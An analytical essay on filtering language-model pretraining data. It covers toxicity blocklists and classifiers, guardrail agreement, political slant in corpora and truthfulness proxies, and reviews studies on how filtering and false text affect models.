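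They also read small samples of the removed pages. In these samples, 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. If the list was meant to remove sexual or offensive text, it removed most of these pages correctly but a large minority wrongly, including legislative debates on same-sex marriage. It also can't catch hatred expressed in ordinary words, such as the column about people from the Marsh. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word blocklists on web text at all.

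A developer can block web addresses instead. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes how the multilingual corpus OSCAR 22.01 used UT1, a collection of address lists that schools use to control internet access and that people and automated programs maintain. The list for adult content has about 3.7 million entries. Filtering by address doesn't mistake a medical page for pornography because of a shared word, but it classifies whole sites rather than individual pages. UT1 also covers sites where users post their own material, including several social networks, since some of that material may be adult. A school may reasonably block such a site entirely, but doing the same for a corpus would also remove everything else that people have written there.

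### Seven systems on the same sentences

If harm were well defined, independent tools for detecting it should largely agree. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compares seven such tools on Common Crawl sentences that mention a person's gender or origin.

Four were filters for training data: the C4 word list (which the paper calls Shutterstock), the Hatebase list of slurs, and the Dolma and HateBERT classifiers. The other three were guardrail models, which check what users and chatbots write to each other: Llama-Guard from Meta, Qwen3Guard from Alibaba, and MD-Judge from an academic safety benchmark.

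They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of sentences on which two systems agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Among the guardrails, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed most, at 0.60. Llama-Guard's agreement was only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. The C4 word list agreed with those two guardrails better than Llama-Guard did, at about 0.50 with each. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail.

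Some of this disagreement is about what counts as harm. Llama-Guard's 14 categories come from Meta's usage policy. Among sentences that no filter had flagged, 69% of its "unsafe" labels were for intellectual property or privacy, which none of the four filters was built to detect. MD-Judge classified 2,948 of the unflagged sentences as toxic or as harmful in how they represent people, which is much closer to what the filters were supposed to find.

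The study is best known for its comparison of groups. These are the shares of sentences that each system flagged:

| System | Sentences mentioning cisgender people | Sentences mentioning transgender people |
|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

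Stranisci and colleagues conclude that the systems disproportionately erase mentions of transgender people, but the table supports a narrower claim. According to their description, it covers only sentences that at least one filter flagged, so it doesn't give the share of all mentions that a filter removes. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 mentions of each group, and the filters together flag 100 mentions of transgender people and 200 of cisgender people. If the word list flags 77 of the 100 and 97 of the 200, its rates among the flagged sentences are 77% and 48.5%, much like those in the table. Yet it has removed a larger share of all mentions of cisgender people (9.7%) than of transgender people (7.7%).

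The description also doesn't quite fit the figures. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one of the four filters, the four rates would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender people they add up to 77.3%, so at least 22.7% of those sentences passed all four filters. The table may still reflect a real disparity, especially as three guardrails with different rules show one in the same direction. But all three partly agree with the C4 word list, so a sample in which that list flagged more of the transgender mentions would also raise the rates at which the guardrails flagged them.

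The most extreme figures are for regions. The C4 word list flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central America, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama-Guard 95.9%. The paper does not report how many sentences mention each region, only that each of the ten regions it compares has at least 50. Central America must have had about 400 or more, because one of its rates is 0.2%, which a smaller group could not produce. The rates for Eastern Europe are consistent with a group of only 63. Such different systems may agree so closely because many of the Central American sentences come from a few similar websites, yet the reported margins of error treat every sentence as independent. The regional rates are therefore a reason to look at those pages, but weak evidence of how filters treat a region.

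### What people would have kept

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two people to judge 500 of the sentences. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged.

These percentages can't be read as error rates for the whole corpus, because the sample deliberately included more of the sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, where a filter is most likely to be wrong. The two annotators, both undergraduate linguistics students, agreed on 85% of the sentences, but chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement, so their kappa was only 0.46. They also had to decide whether to remove a "document" after reading one sentence of it.

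The annotators considered the harm of keeping each text and the harm of removing it, and often found that either choice could do harm. They marked an advertisement for webcam performers for removal because it treated sex workers as goods. They marked an advertisement for escorts in Hyderabad to be kept because some sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. Another reader could easily have made the opposite decision in each case. A longer list of examples would not help much, because the disagreement is about which harm matters more.

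Other cases were simpler. Dolma flagged a sentence about how doctors scrape a wart to examine it, and an annotator wanted to keep it for people with warts. A filter that removes this sentence is simply wrong, and better training labels could correct it.

### What removal does to a model

A developer might accept many wrongly removed pages if the model became much less toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) measured both sides of this trade-off in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They used Perspective API's definition of toxic text, which is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make somebody leave a discussion. They explicitly excluded biases that appear only statistically, across many samples.

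They trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing documents with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents respectively. The score is meant to be the probability that a text is toxic, so the strictest filter removed pages with up to a 95% estimated chance of being non-toxic. It removed 78% of C4 documents, although only 0.6% scored 0.5 or more.

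Filtering did make the model less toxic. When the researchers generated 25 continuations of each non-toxic prompt, the chance that at least one scored as toxic fell from 44% to 17%. But the model's loss rose to about the level of a model less than a third its size trained on unfiltered text. Loss rose by 0.17 on the texts least likely to be toxic and by 0.90 on those most likely to be. The developer presumably wanted much of the larger increase, since a model that predicts insults badly is less likely to write them. As an unwanted side effect, loss also rose more for text about women than about men, and more for text about ethnic minorities than about European Americans.

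Toxicity scores became less reliable as filtering became stricter. Human raters judged far fewer of the outputs that Perspective API had scored above 0.75 to be toxic than the scores implied, and after strong detoxification, most of these outputs were not toxic. Of the strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who kept filtering to lower the score might mostly be teaching the model to avoid that word.

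Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, traced a similar effect to the labels. They tried four ways to make a finished model, GPT-2, less toxic rather than filtering its pretraining data. These included further training on harmless comments and steering the model with a toxicity classifier. When they steered it with the classifier, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in mainstream white American English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention a minority identity.

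Many toxic comments are aimed at minorities, so words for minorities become associated with the label "toxic". Annotators who don't know African American English also mistake it for abuse. A classifier learns both patterns and applies them to harmless text. All four methods depended on labelled comments from Jigsaw, the Google unit that developed Perspective API, and the Dolma filter also learned from Jigsaw data. Filters for pretraining are therefore likely to make the same errors, though the experiment doesn't test this.

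Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that some toxic pages should stay in the training corpus, because a model trained on toxic text is easier to correct afterwards. They trained models of one billion parameters on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the corpus, and the amount of C4 text stayed the same.

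Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. Many concepts correspond to directions in the space of a model's internal numbers. If *v*ᵢ is the direction for concept *i*, with length 1, its entanglement is

*E*ᵢ = max over all other concepts *j* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|.

A concept's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all other concepts' directions and 1 if it coincides with one of them. In a tiny artificial network, concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled. If toxicity is rare and therefore entangled, pushing the model away from it also disturbs unrelated abilities.

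To test this, Li, Chen and colleagues pushed the models away from toxicity while they generated text, a method called steering, and scored the results with Perspective API on two sets of prompts. Lower is better in every column:

| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
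| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

As expected, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic before steering. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the other model, at almost the same loss. The results with strong steering are harder to compare because the 4chan model's loss rose much more. Beyond 10%, the benefit began to shrink.

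The benefit also depended on the correction method. With DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, adding 10% 4chan text lowered the ToxiGen score from 38.9 to 27.5. With ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, it lowered the score only from 39.3 to 37.6.

The models were small, and all were scored with Perspective API, which has known weaknesses. The result is also less attractive for a developer who publishes the uncorrected model, since anyone can then run it without steering. Still, like Longpre and colleagues' results on toxicity filtering, it undermines an assumption behind most harm filters, that a page that is bad to read is also bad to train on. A harm rubric should therefore specify whether it is about the text or the model, because the two can require opposite decisions.

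### Left and right in training corpora

None of these filters addresses slant, although political slant is probably the form of bias people argue about most. Ceron and colleagues tried to measure it by drawing random samples from four pretraining corpora and having two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, label each document. If one model labelled a document "neutral" and the other "left" or "right", they used the political label. If one labelled it "left" and the other "right", they used Gemma's label.

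| Corpus | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3, pretraining) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3, midtraining) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (an older mixed corpus) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

About 95% of the documents were neutral or had nothing to do with politics. Among the rest, left-leaning documents were more common in every corpus.

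How much this means depends on the labels. The prompt defines left and right by the positions of the two main American parties and lists examples of partisan vocabulary, such as "death tax" for the right and "estate tax" for the left. But "estate tax" is also the tax's legal name, so even a neutral guide for accountants would contain a term listed as left-leaning. The language models may well have ignored the term, as they were also told to consider positions and omissions.

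On test articles, the classifier missed more left-leaning texts than right-leaning ones, so Ceron and colleagues think the true left-to-right ratio may be higher. This assumes that missed documents are the only errors. In a corpus where nearly everything is neutral, mislabelling even a small share of the neutral pages could change the ratio in either direction. Their news test set was only 39% neutral and their web test set had no neutral pages, so neither shows how often this happens.

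They also checked the result against the documents' source websites. Among political documents from 94 known news outlets, between 80% and 86% came from left-leaning outlets. However, 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were left-leaning, so the figures are close to what one would expect if every outlet contributed equally. They had also selected the documents with the same classifier they wanted to check. The excess of left-leaning documents is probably real, given how consistent it is, but its size is uncertain.

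Differences in filtering seemed to matter little. For eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, Ceron and colleagues calculated each corpus's stance as

(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*),

where *S* is the number of documents that support a policy and *O* the number that oppose it. If 80 support it and 20 oppose it, the stance is 0.6. The four corpora had very similar patterns across the eight issues, with an average correlation of 0.96, although the strength of the stance differed on foreign and economic policy. This fits the view that filters for quality and toxicity leave political slant mostly alone. It is indirect evidence, since the study compared corpora that developers had already filtered, not one corpus before and after filtering.

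Models' answers followed the same pattern. The researchers took 239 statements from European voting advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each from every model, varying the wording and the instructions. Across the eight issues, the stances of models and of their training data had an average correlation of 0.88. (For Pythia, which trained on The Pile, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant.)

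Ceron and colleagues say that this does not prove causation. The small number of issues is one reason for caution. Another is that the corpora are so similar that a model's stances would probably also correlate with a corpus it had never trained on. A better test would change the political mix of one corpus, train two otherwise identical models on the original and changed versions, and compare their answers.

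### Three targets for balance

Even with perfect measurements, a developer would still need to know what ratio to aim for. In an invented example, the corpus has 7,000 documents that say a night-time curfew for teenagers reduces crime and 3,000 that say it doesn't. In a survey, 60% of adults say it does and 40% say it doesn't. A review of the research finds that 10% of the evidence, weighted by study quality, supports the claim that curfews reduce crime and 90% supports the claim that they don't.

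If the developer can only remove documents and wants to remove as few as possible, all three targets mean keeping the 3,000 that say no:

| Target | Desired share, yes to no | "Yes" documents kept | "Yes" documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 : 50 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Shares of the population | 60 : 40 | 4,500 | 2,500 |
| Weight of evidence | 10 : 90 | 333 | 6,667 |

The same article in favour of curfews has a 64% chance of being kept under the population target and a 5% chance under the evidence target.

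A developer can give each side an equal share without a survey or a review, but somebody has to decide what the sides are. If the developer splits "no" into "curfews have no effect" and "curfews increase crime", the share for "yes" falls from a half to a third. Equal shares also give a view hardly anyone holds as much room as one nearly everyone holds. Ceron and colleagues reject equal balance as a goal partly because it could mean including defences of Nazism. They want developers to document the political composition of their data instead, so that others can trace a model's behaviour to it.

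The share of people who give each answer depends on which population the developer surveys. Teenagers might answer differently from adults, and Brazilians from Norwegians, and a model may serve all of them. Answers can also change between the survey and the model's release. On factual questions, the majority can also be wrong.

Using the weight of evidence as the target avoids that problem, but only for factual questions. Research can show whether curfews reduce crime, but whether a city should have one also depends on how much a teenager's freedom is worth, which studies can't settle. Many documents discuss both questions, so the developer would have to separate them before applying the target, and someone would still have to judge the studies.

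A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate its answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of these. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

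The order thus defines neutrality by a model's outputs and its developer's intentions, and sets no ratio for training data. Its truth-seeking principle comes closest to the weight of evidence, but only for factual questions. A developer who trains on the 7,000 and 3,000 curfew documents unchanged has not intentionally built in a judgement, even if the model ends up favouring curfews. Removing 4,000 documents to make the shares equal, however, is a deliberate choice about a political subject. An agency would have to decide, with little guidance from the definition, whether that choice introduced a judgement or corrected one.

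## Truthfulness: why a document cannot simply be marked true or false

A developer who wants a corpus to follow the weight of evidence has to know which documents are accurate. The obvious rule is to remove the false ones. *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, a tutorial on medical language models, recommends removing any sample with harmful content, and it lists spreading misinformation as a kind of harm. The tutorial covers collections of instructions and example answers, which are far smaller than a pretraining corpus.

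The rule is hard to apply to web pages, because individual claims are true or false and a page usually contains many of them. The museum's cigarette advertisement makes at least two false claims (that Larkfields are gentle on the throat and that years of tests support them). "SMOKE LARKFIELD" is an order, so it is neither true nor false. The curator's note adds four true claims. A rule that removes every document containing a false claim would remove the curator's correction along with the advertisement. A rule that allows false claims as long as they are a minority would keep the page, but it would remove a list of ten myths under a single line that labels them all false.

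Many texts also contain false sentences that nobody is asserting, or sentences whose truth nobody can settle. All of these examples are invented:

| Kind of text | Example | What a rule has to allow for |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | A novel in which Napoleon wins at Waterloo | The writer doesn't claim that it happened |
| Quotation | "The minister said that crime had halved" | The report can be true even if the minister was wrong |
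| Debunking | The curator's note | It repeats a falsehood in order to reject it |
| Satire | A spoof report that Parliament will move to the Moon | It is false on purpose, and the writer expects readers to notice |
| Outdated fact | A 1990 guidebook that gives a town 40,000 inhabitants | The figure was right when the book came out |
| Forecast | "House prices will fall next year" | A well-reasoned forecast can turn out wrong |
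| Open dispute | Two historians who blame different governments for a war | There is no settled answer to check against |

A developer could write a separate instruction for each kind of document, but a program would have to recognise the kind before applying the instruction. This is hard with good satire, because it looks like news.

### A guideline that used to be right

Outdated advice is the hardest of these cases, because it is sincere, careful and often official. Suppose that in 2008 a medical society told doctors to keep patients in bed for five days after a certain operation, and the best trials of the time supported this. In 2018, after better trials, the society replaced that guideline with one that said to get patients up the next day, but the 2008 version is still online.

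| Rule | Museum page | 2008 guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a document that contains a false claim | Removed | Removed |
| Remove a document that endorses a claim now known to be false | Kept | Removed |
| Remove a document that endorses a claim that was unreasonable when it appeared | Kept | Kept |

Applying the second rule requires a program that can distinguish endorsing a claim from mentioning it, which GPT-4 often failed to do in Gligorić and colleagues' tests. The third rule also requires the document's date and a record of the evidence available at the time. It is fair to the society, and a historian of medicine would want it. But a model trained on enough old guidelines may recommend five days of bed rest, so a hospital would want the second rule.

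Such reversals are less common than the phrase "outdated knowledge" implies. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collected the conclusions of systematic reviews by Cochrane, which weighs the published evidence on medical questions. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 questions more than once, and for 512 of them the verdict had changed between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". In 237 cases the older verdict was "not enough information". For example, a 2011 review called for better studies of long-term antibiotics against urinary infections in children, and a 2019 review concluded that they may help a little. The older review's uncertainty was justified. In another 160 cases the newer verdict was "not enough information". That leaves 115 verdicts that flipped between "supported" and "refuted", but a rule against superseded reviews would remove the older reviews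 for all 512 questions.

### The reputation of the source

Since nobody can check every claim, developers need a proxy for truth, such as the reputation of the website. *CRED-1* (2026), an open dataset for countering misinformation, merges two existing lists into one of 2,672 web domains, with labels such as fake, conspiracy, biased and satire. When the two lists disagree about a site, *CRED-1* assigns the less credible label. This is a cautious choice for a tool that warns readers, but using the dataset to filter a corpus would remove satire along with fabricated news and settle every disagreement between raters in favour of removal.

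The larger problem is that most websites have no rating. Media Bias/Fact Check, a widely used rating service, rates about 8,000 domains, according to *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025). That study left unrated sites out of its calculations, but a filter has to keep or remove every page. A Google dataset from 2014 covered 26 million websites, so 8,000 ratings would reach about 0.03% of them. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models treat news brands, acknowledges that the ratings are contested and centred on the English-speaking world. Raters also need expertise. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), annotators without it overestimated the credibility of mainstream news outlets.

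A classifier can extend the ratings to sites that no person has rated. *CrediBench* (2025) does this with Common Crawl data, using a site's text, its links and how both change over time, and sorts sites into credible and not credible with 85% accuracy. But its 662,000 labelled domains include phishing and malware sites as well as misinformation, and recognising a phishing site is a different task from recognising a false claim. Sites of medium credibility are probably the hardest to classify. *The Synthetic Web* (2026), a set of artificial websites for testing AI agents, leaves them out because models had trouble telling them from sites of high or low credibility.

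Even a perfect rating applies to a whole site, and the site's pages can differ in accuracy. The medical society presumably has an excellent reputation, so its 2008 guideline passes. The museum may have no rating.

### Agreement with a knowledge base

A more direct approach is to compare a page's claims with a store of known facts. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, did this at Google on a scale that few later projects have matched. Sixteen extraction programs turned more than two billion web pages into 2.8 billion "triples" of subject, property and value, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). The researchers then looked each triple up in Freebase, a public database of facts:

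- If Freebase had the same value, they counted the triple as true.
- If it had only a different value for that property, they counted the triple as false.
- If it had no value for the property, they left the triple undecided.

This settled only 26% of the triples. The second step can also mark a true triple as false. If Freebase lists only one of a singer's two children, the triple from a page that names the other child is marked false.

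Most of the "false" triples came from the extraction programs, which Dong and colleagues note make mistakes far more often than websites do. In their illustration, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two as Kenyan, and two give none. Five programs of varying reliability read the eight pages and produce 12 triples for each country, so the two answers appear tied. The researchers therefore estimated the reliability of the programs separately from that of the pages.

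Any such database is unlikely to contain "gentle on the throat" or a conclusion like "the benefit may be small". It might contain the advice on bed rest, but the verdict would then depend on when somebody last updated the entry. If the entry was old, the 2018 guideline would count as false.

### Agreement among documents

Dong and colleagues used Freebase mainly to test their results. Their method itself has the pages vote on every value, whether or not Freebase lists it. They defined a source's accuracy *A* as the probability that a value it gives is correct. A source that is wrong picks one of *n* false values at random. Nobody knows the accuracies or the true values at the start, so the method estimates each from the other:

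1. Give every source the same accuracy, for example 0.8.
2. Work out how probable each value is, given which sources support it.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the values it gives.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

In step 2, each source multiplies the odds of the value it supports by *nA* / (1 − *A*). If *n* = 10, this factor is 90 for a source with an accuracy of 0.9 and 10 for a source with an accuracy of 0.5. If three sources with an accuracy of 0.5 support one date for a battle and one source with an accuracy of 0.9 supports another, the first date has a weight of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 and the second has a weight of 90. The nine remaining dates have a weight of 1 each, so the first date gets a probability of 1,000 / 1,099, or 91%.

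That is sensible if the three sources are independent, since they would rarely give the same wrong date by chance. If two of them copied the third, they should count as one vote, and the probability should be 10 / 109, or 9%. Copying is common on the web. Dong and colleagues knew of methods for detecting it but considered applying them to billions of sources an open problem.

Still, the scores distinguished trustworthiness from popularity. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, Google's measure of how well linked a page is, but all 15 were in the less trustworthy half by the new score. When the researchers checked 100 of the highest-scoring sites by hand, 85 were trustworthy, and only 20 of those 85 had a high PageRank. But a page needed at least five correctly extracted triples to get a score, and only 119 million pages, about 6% of the total, had that many.

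Voting works especially badly for outdated advice, because old claims have had more time to spread. Vladika and colleagues counted how often the titles of Cochrane reviews appear in Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, and found that the average fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. Ten years of leaflets and blog posts would likewise outnumber the 2018 guideline. It is less clear whether this makes models repeat old verdicts. The eight models that Vladika and colleagues tested gave the outdated verdict for between 32% and 41% of the 512 questions whose verdict had changed, while guessing among the three possible verdicts would give 33%.

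### A language model's opinion

The newest proxy is to ask a language model how accurate a document is, and Edu-QuRating includes such a score. The method needs no database, works on any subject and can take a curator's note into account. It also makes it easy to confuse accuracy with density of information. Compare two invented sentences:

- The treaty was signed in spring.
- Eleven delegates signed the treaty in Lisbon on 4 April 1831.

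The second gives more facts, but if the signing took place on 6 May, it is false while the first is still true. A rater who can't look the date up may well prefer the second, because precision is usually a sign of care. *TRACE* (2025) scores the reliability of web text with a model of about one billion parameters. Its prompt includes this preference, since it treats a statement as more reliable if transparent methods such as statistical data support it. This criterion concerns the evidence behind a statement, but a small model given only the text can detect little more than whether it contains numbers.

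There is a deeper difficulty. The rating model learned what it knows from an earlier corpus, and its ratings now decide what the next model will learn. Suppose that 70% of the documents on every question are right and 30% are wrong. The rater has its own answer to each question, keeps 90% of the documents that agree with it and removes 90% of the others. Per 100 documents:

| The rater's own answer | Right documents kept | Wrong documents kept | Share right afterwards |
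|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 63 | 3 | 95% |
| Incorrect | 7 | 27 | 21% |

If the rater is correct on nine questions out of ten, the average share of right documents rises from 70% to 88%. A developer who looked only at the average would see an improvement. But on the tenth question, the corpus goes from mostly right to mostly wrong, and if the next model serves as the next rater, it will mark the wrong answer as correct with more confidence.

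A rater can also reject a true claim because it is unfamiliar. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a filter that uses a model's internal numbers to predict whether a claim is supported. For one model, Llama 2, the filter rejected every claim from a set of Wikipedia biographies. New discoveries are unfamiliar to every existing model, so this kind of error would most affect the documents that are most useful for training a new model.

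Agreement with professional ratings doesn't show that a language model can judge reliability independently of its training text. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), models classified news outlets by reliability without a definition or any way to look things up, so they could use only what they had learned in training. A model that agrees with the professionals may just have learned the outlets' reputations from its training text.

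Giving the rater a current reference to check against should help, but results from a related task suggest it may not be enough. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the updated guideline and asked for clinical recommendations. One small model, Qwen3-4B, recognised the revision in 90.8% of its answers but fully incorporated it in only 58.5%. Even the strongest model had a gap of 20 percentage points between the two. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that outdated recommendations are harder to detect when they cite evidence that was valid under earlier standards, as the 2008 guideline does.

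### The price of checking every claim

The alternative is to check claims one by one. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* does this on a small scale. One language model splits each sentence into "atomic" claims, and a second estimates the probability that a reference document supports each claim. A claim passes if that probability is above 50%. Every text was about a person, a plot or a medical term with its own Wikipedia article, which served as the reference. An ordinary web page has no such matching article, so the program would first have to find a reference.

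If a document contains 20 claims and checking each one costs a tenth of a cent (an assumed price that includes the search for a reference), a billion documents would need 20 billion checks, which would cost $20 million. Checking the 9.7 billion documents that remained in the Olmo 3 pool after deduplication would cost $194 million. By comparison, Ettinger and colleagues' first round of filtering cost at most $50 per billion documents. A person who spent five minutes on each claim would need more than 800,000 working years to check a billion documents. A cascade like Yandex's could save much of the money if a cheaper program can identify the doubtful pages.

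Money might be the smaller obstacle. Suppose that each check is right 95% of the time, for true and false claims alike, and that the errors are independent. A document with 20 true claims passes all 20 checks with a probability of 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The developer would lose nearly two thirds of the flawless documents. Tolerating a few failed checks saves more of them, but it also lets through documents with a real error:

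| Failed checks allowed | Flawless documents kept | Documents with one false claim kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 2% |
| One | 74% | 40% |
| Two | 92% | 76% |

If a single failed check rejects a document, each check would have to be right 99.5% of the time to keep 90% of the flawless documents. In practice, checking errors tend to cluster, since a checker that gets one sentence about tax law wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. Because of this clustering, more flawless documents would pass than the table implies, but the failures would be concentrated in difficult subjects.

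Removing only the claims that fail, instead of the whole document, would discard just one true claim in twenty, but it could remove the advertisement and leave the curator's note that corrects it.

### What false text does to a model

Whether all this effort is worthwhile depends on how much damage false text does. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, took four models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and continued their pretraining on texts about 52 simple facts, such as the capital of France. A varying share of the texts gave a plausible wrong answer. The researchers then measured how often the models came to prefer it:

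| Share of texts with the wrong answer | Wrong answer preferred |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

(The abstract gives "over 55%" for everything from 50% upwards, which the detailed results don't support.) The models mostly switched from one answer to the other, often abruptly after a long stretch without change, rather than becoming unsure. TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, largely did not detect the difference.

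The percentages in the left-hand column are shares of the texts about a given fact, because the models trained only on those texts. They aren't comparable to a corpus in which 10% of all documents contain errors, because errors about different facts don't reinforce each other. In Mohri and colleagues' search for pages on medical genetics, about 8% of the pages that took a side took the wrong one, which corresponds to the top row. The share of false texts could be far higher for a rumour that few people have refuted.

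One of the sample texts with a planted wrong answer shows how hard it can be to label a claim false. The question is which rubber object hockey players hit back and forth. The correct answer is a puck, and the planted answer is a ball. In the news version, a city announces a street hockey tournament and asks players to bring a rubber ball. People do play street hockey with a ball, so the text is plausible as news.

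Asking a model directly for a fact can miss much of the effect of training it on a false version. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with a thousand for each country. The models then preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct tests. The models also played a game in which a fixed program picks the capital from eight cards, using only the model's yes-or-no answers to questions like "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" After the training, the program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. Accuracy fell by more than that in most models, because contradictory answers often led the program to a city that was neither the true capital nor the false one. Gemma 2's accuracy fell from 88% to 62%.

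Further training on the true capitals corrected the models' direct answers but did not always restore their performance in the game. In the experiment where false statements had replaced true ones, the corrected models preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct tests but won only 10.8% of the games, slightly below chance. Models that had never trained on the false statements won 88.4% after the same further training. In the experiment where the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, the damage was much smaller, and accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. The first result comes from three runs of a small model, so it shows that such damage can happen but is little evidence of how common it is.

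Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. According to the police, 183 people faced legal action over the fires, and 24 of them were charged with lighting fires deliberately. After training on the posts, a model mentioned arrests for arson in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of those 15 answers contained the number 183.

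The researchers then varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but used the phrase "arrests for arson" still produced the false story in 58% of answers. Passages that gave the wrong number, 183, but used the correct legal wording never produced it. A claim checker that compares figures with a database would therefore have approved the more harmful text.

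### Whether factual training text makes a model factual

It seems natural that a model trained on more accurate text should make fewer errors. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* reports a case where it didn't. The researchers took finished models of about 7 billion parameters and fine-tuned them (trained them briefly on examples of a task) to write biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions. The examples came either from Wikipedia or from the model's own writing. The figures for one model, Mistral, on biographies are typical:

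| Training examples | Supported claims in new biographies |
|---|---|
| None | 29.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% |
| Model's own text, keeping claims that Wikipedia supports | 69.5% |
| Model's own text, keeping claims that its internal state marks as true | 76.6% |

The examples in the last row were less accurate than those in the row above but gave the better result. According to the researchers, this is because Wikipedia contains facts the model never learned. Fine-tuning on those facts teaches it to make statements about things it hasn't learned, and it then does the same for people it has learned little about. Examples that match what the model already learned teach it to stay within that knowledge.

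Part of the gain comes from writing less. The original model made about 63 claims per biography, of which roughly 19 were supported. The best version made about 10, of which roughly 8 were supported, so users get far fewer errors but also fewer facts. It also declined 29% of the requests, up from 1% for the original.

Pretraining data still needs care. Fine-tuning in these experiments mainly changed which parts of its knowledge a model stated. That knowledge came from pretraining, and a model has nothing accurate to draw on if its corpus taught it nothing true about a subject. The result does count against treating "factual" as a property of a text alone, since the same accurate biography can help one model and mislead another whose pretraining data didn't cover the person.

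### The case for keeping falsehoods

Some falsehoods belong in a corpus. A model that has never encountered the claim that doctors recommended cigarettes can't explain why it was misleading, and may not recognise it when a user repeats it. Historians, fact-checkers and doctors whose patients have read something alarming need a model that can describe what people wrongly believe. Removing false texts also doesn't supply the correct information. Tian and Rizoiu asked their bushfire models how many people the police had charged with lighting fires deliberately, and checked whether the answers fell on the right side of two thresholds, 50 and 100. The models trained on the false posts got 86 of 96 cases wrong, compared with 68 for those trained on unrelated text and 48 for those trained on corrected versions of the posts.

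However, a model that can recognise a false claim may still repeat it. *When Helpfulness Backfires* found that models did not reliably refuse requests for medical misinformation, even when they had the knowledge to see that the request was flawed. Telling a model which source to distrust is not enough either. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), an unreliable source influenced the summaries of every model tested, despite instructions to ignore it. These models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the argument for keeping falsehoods in training texts assumes that a model will use them only to recognise false claims, and exposure alone does not ensure that.

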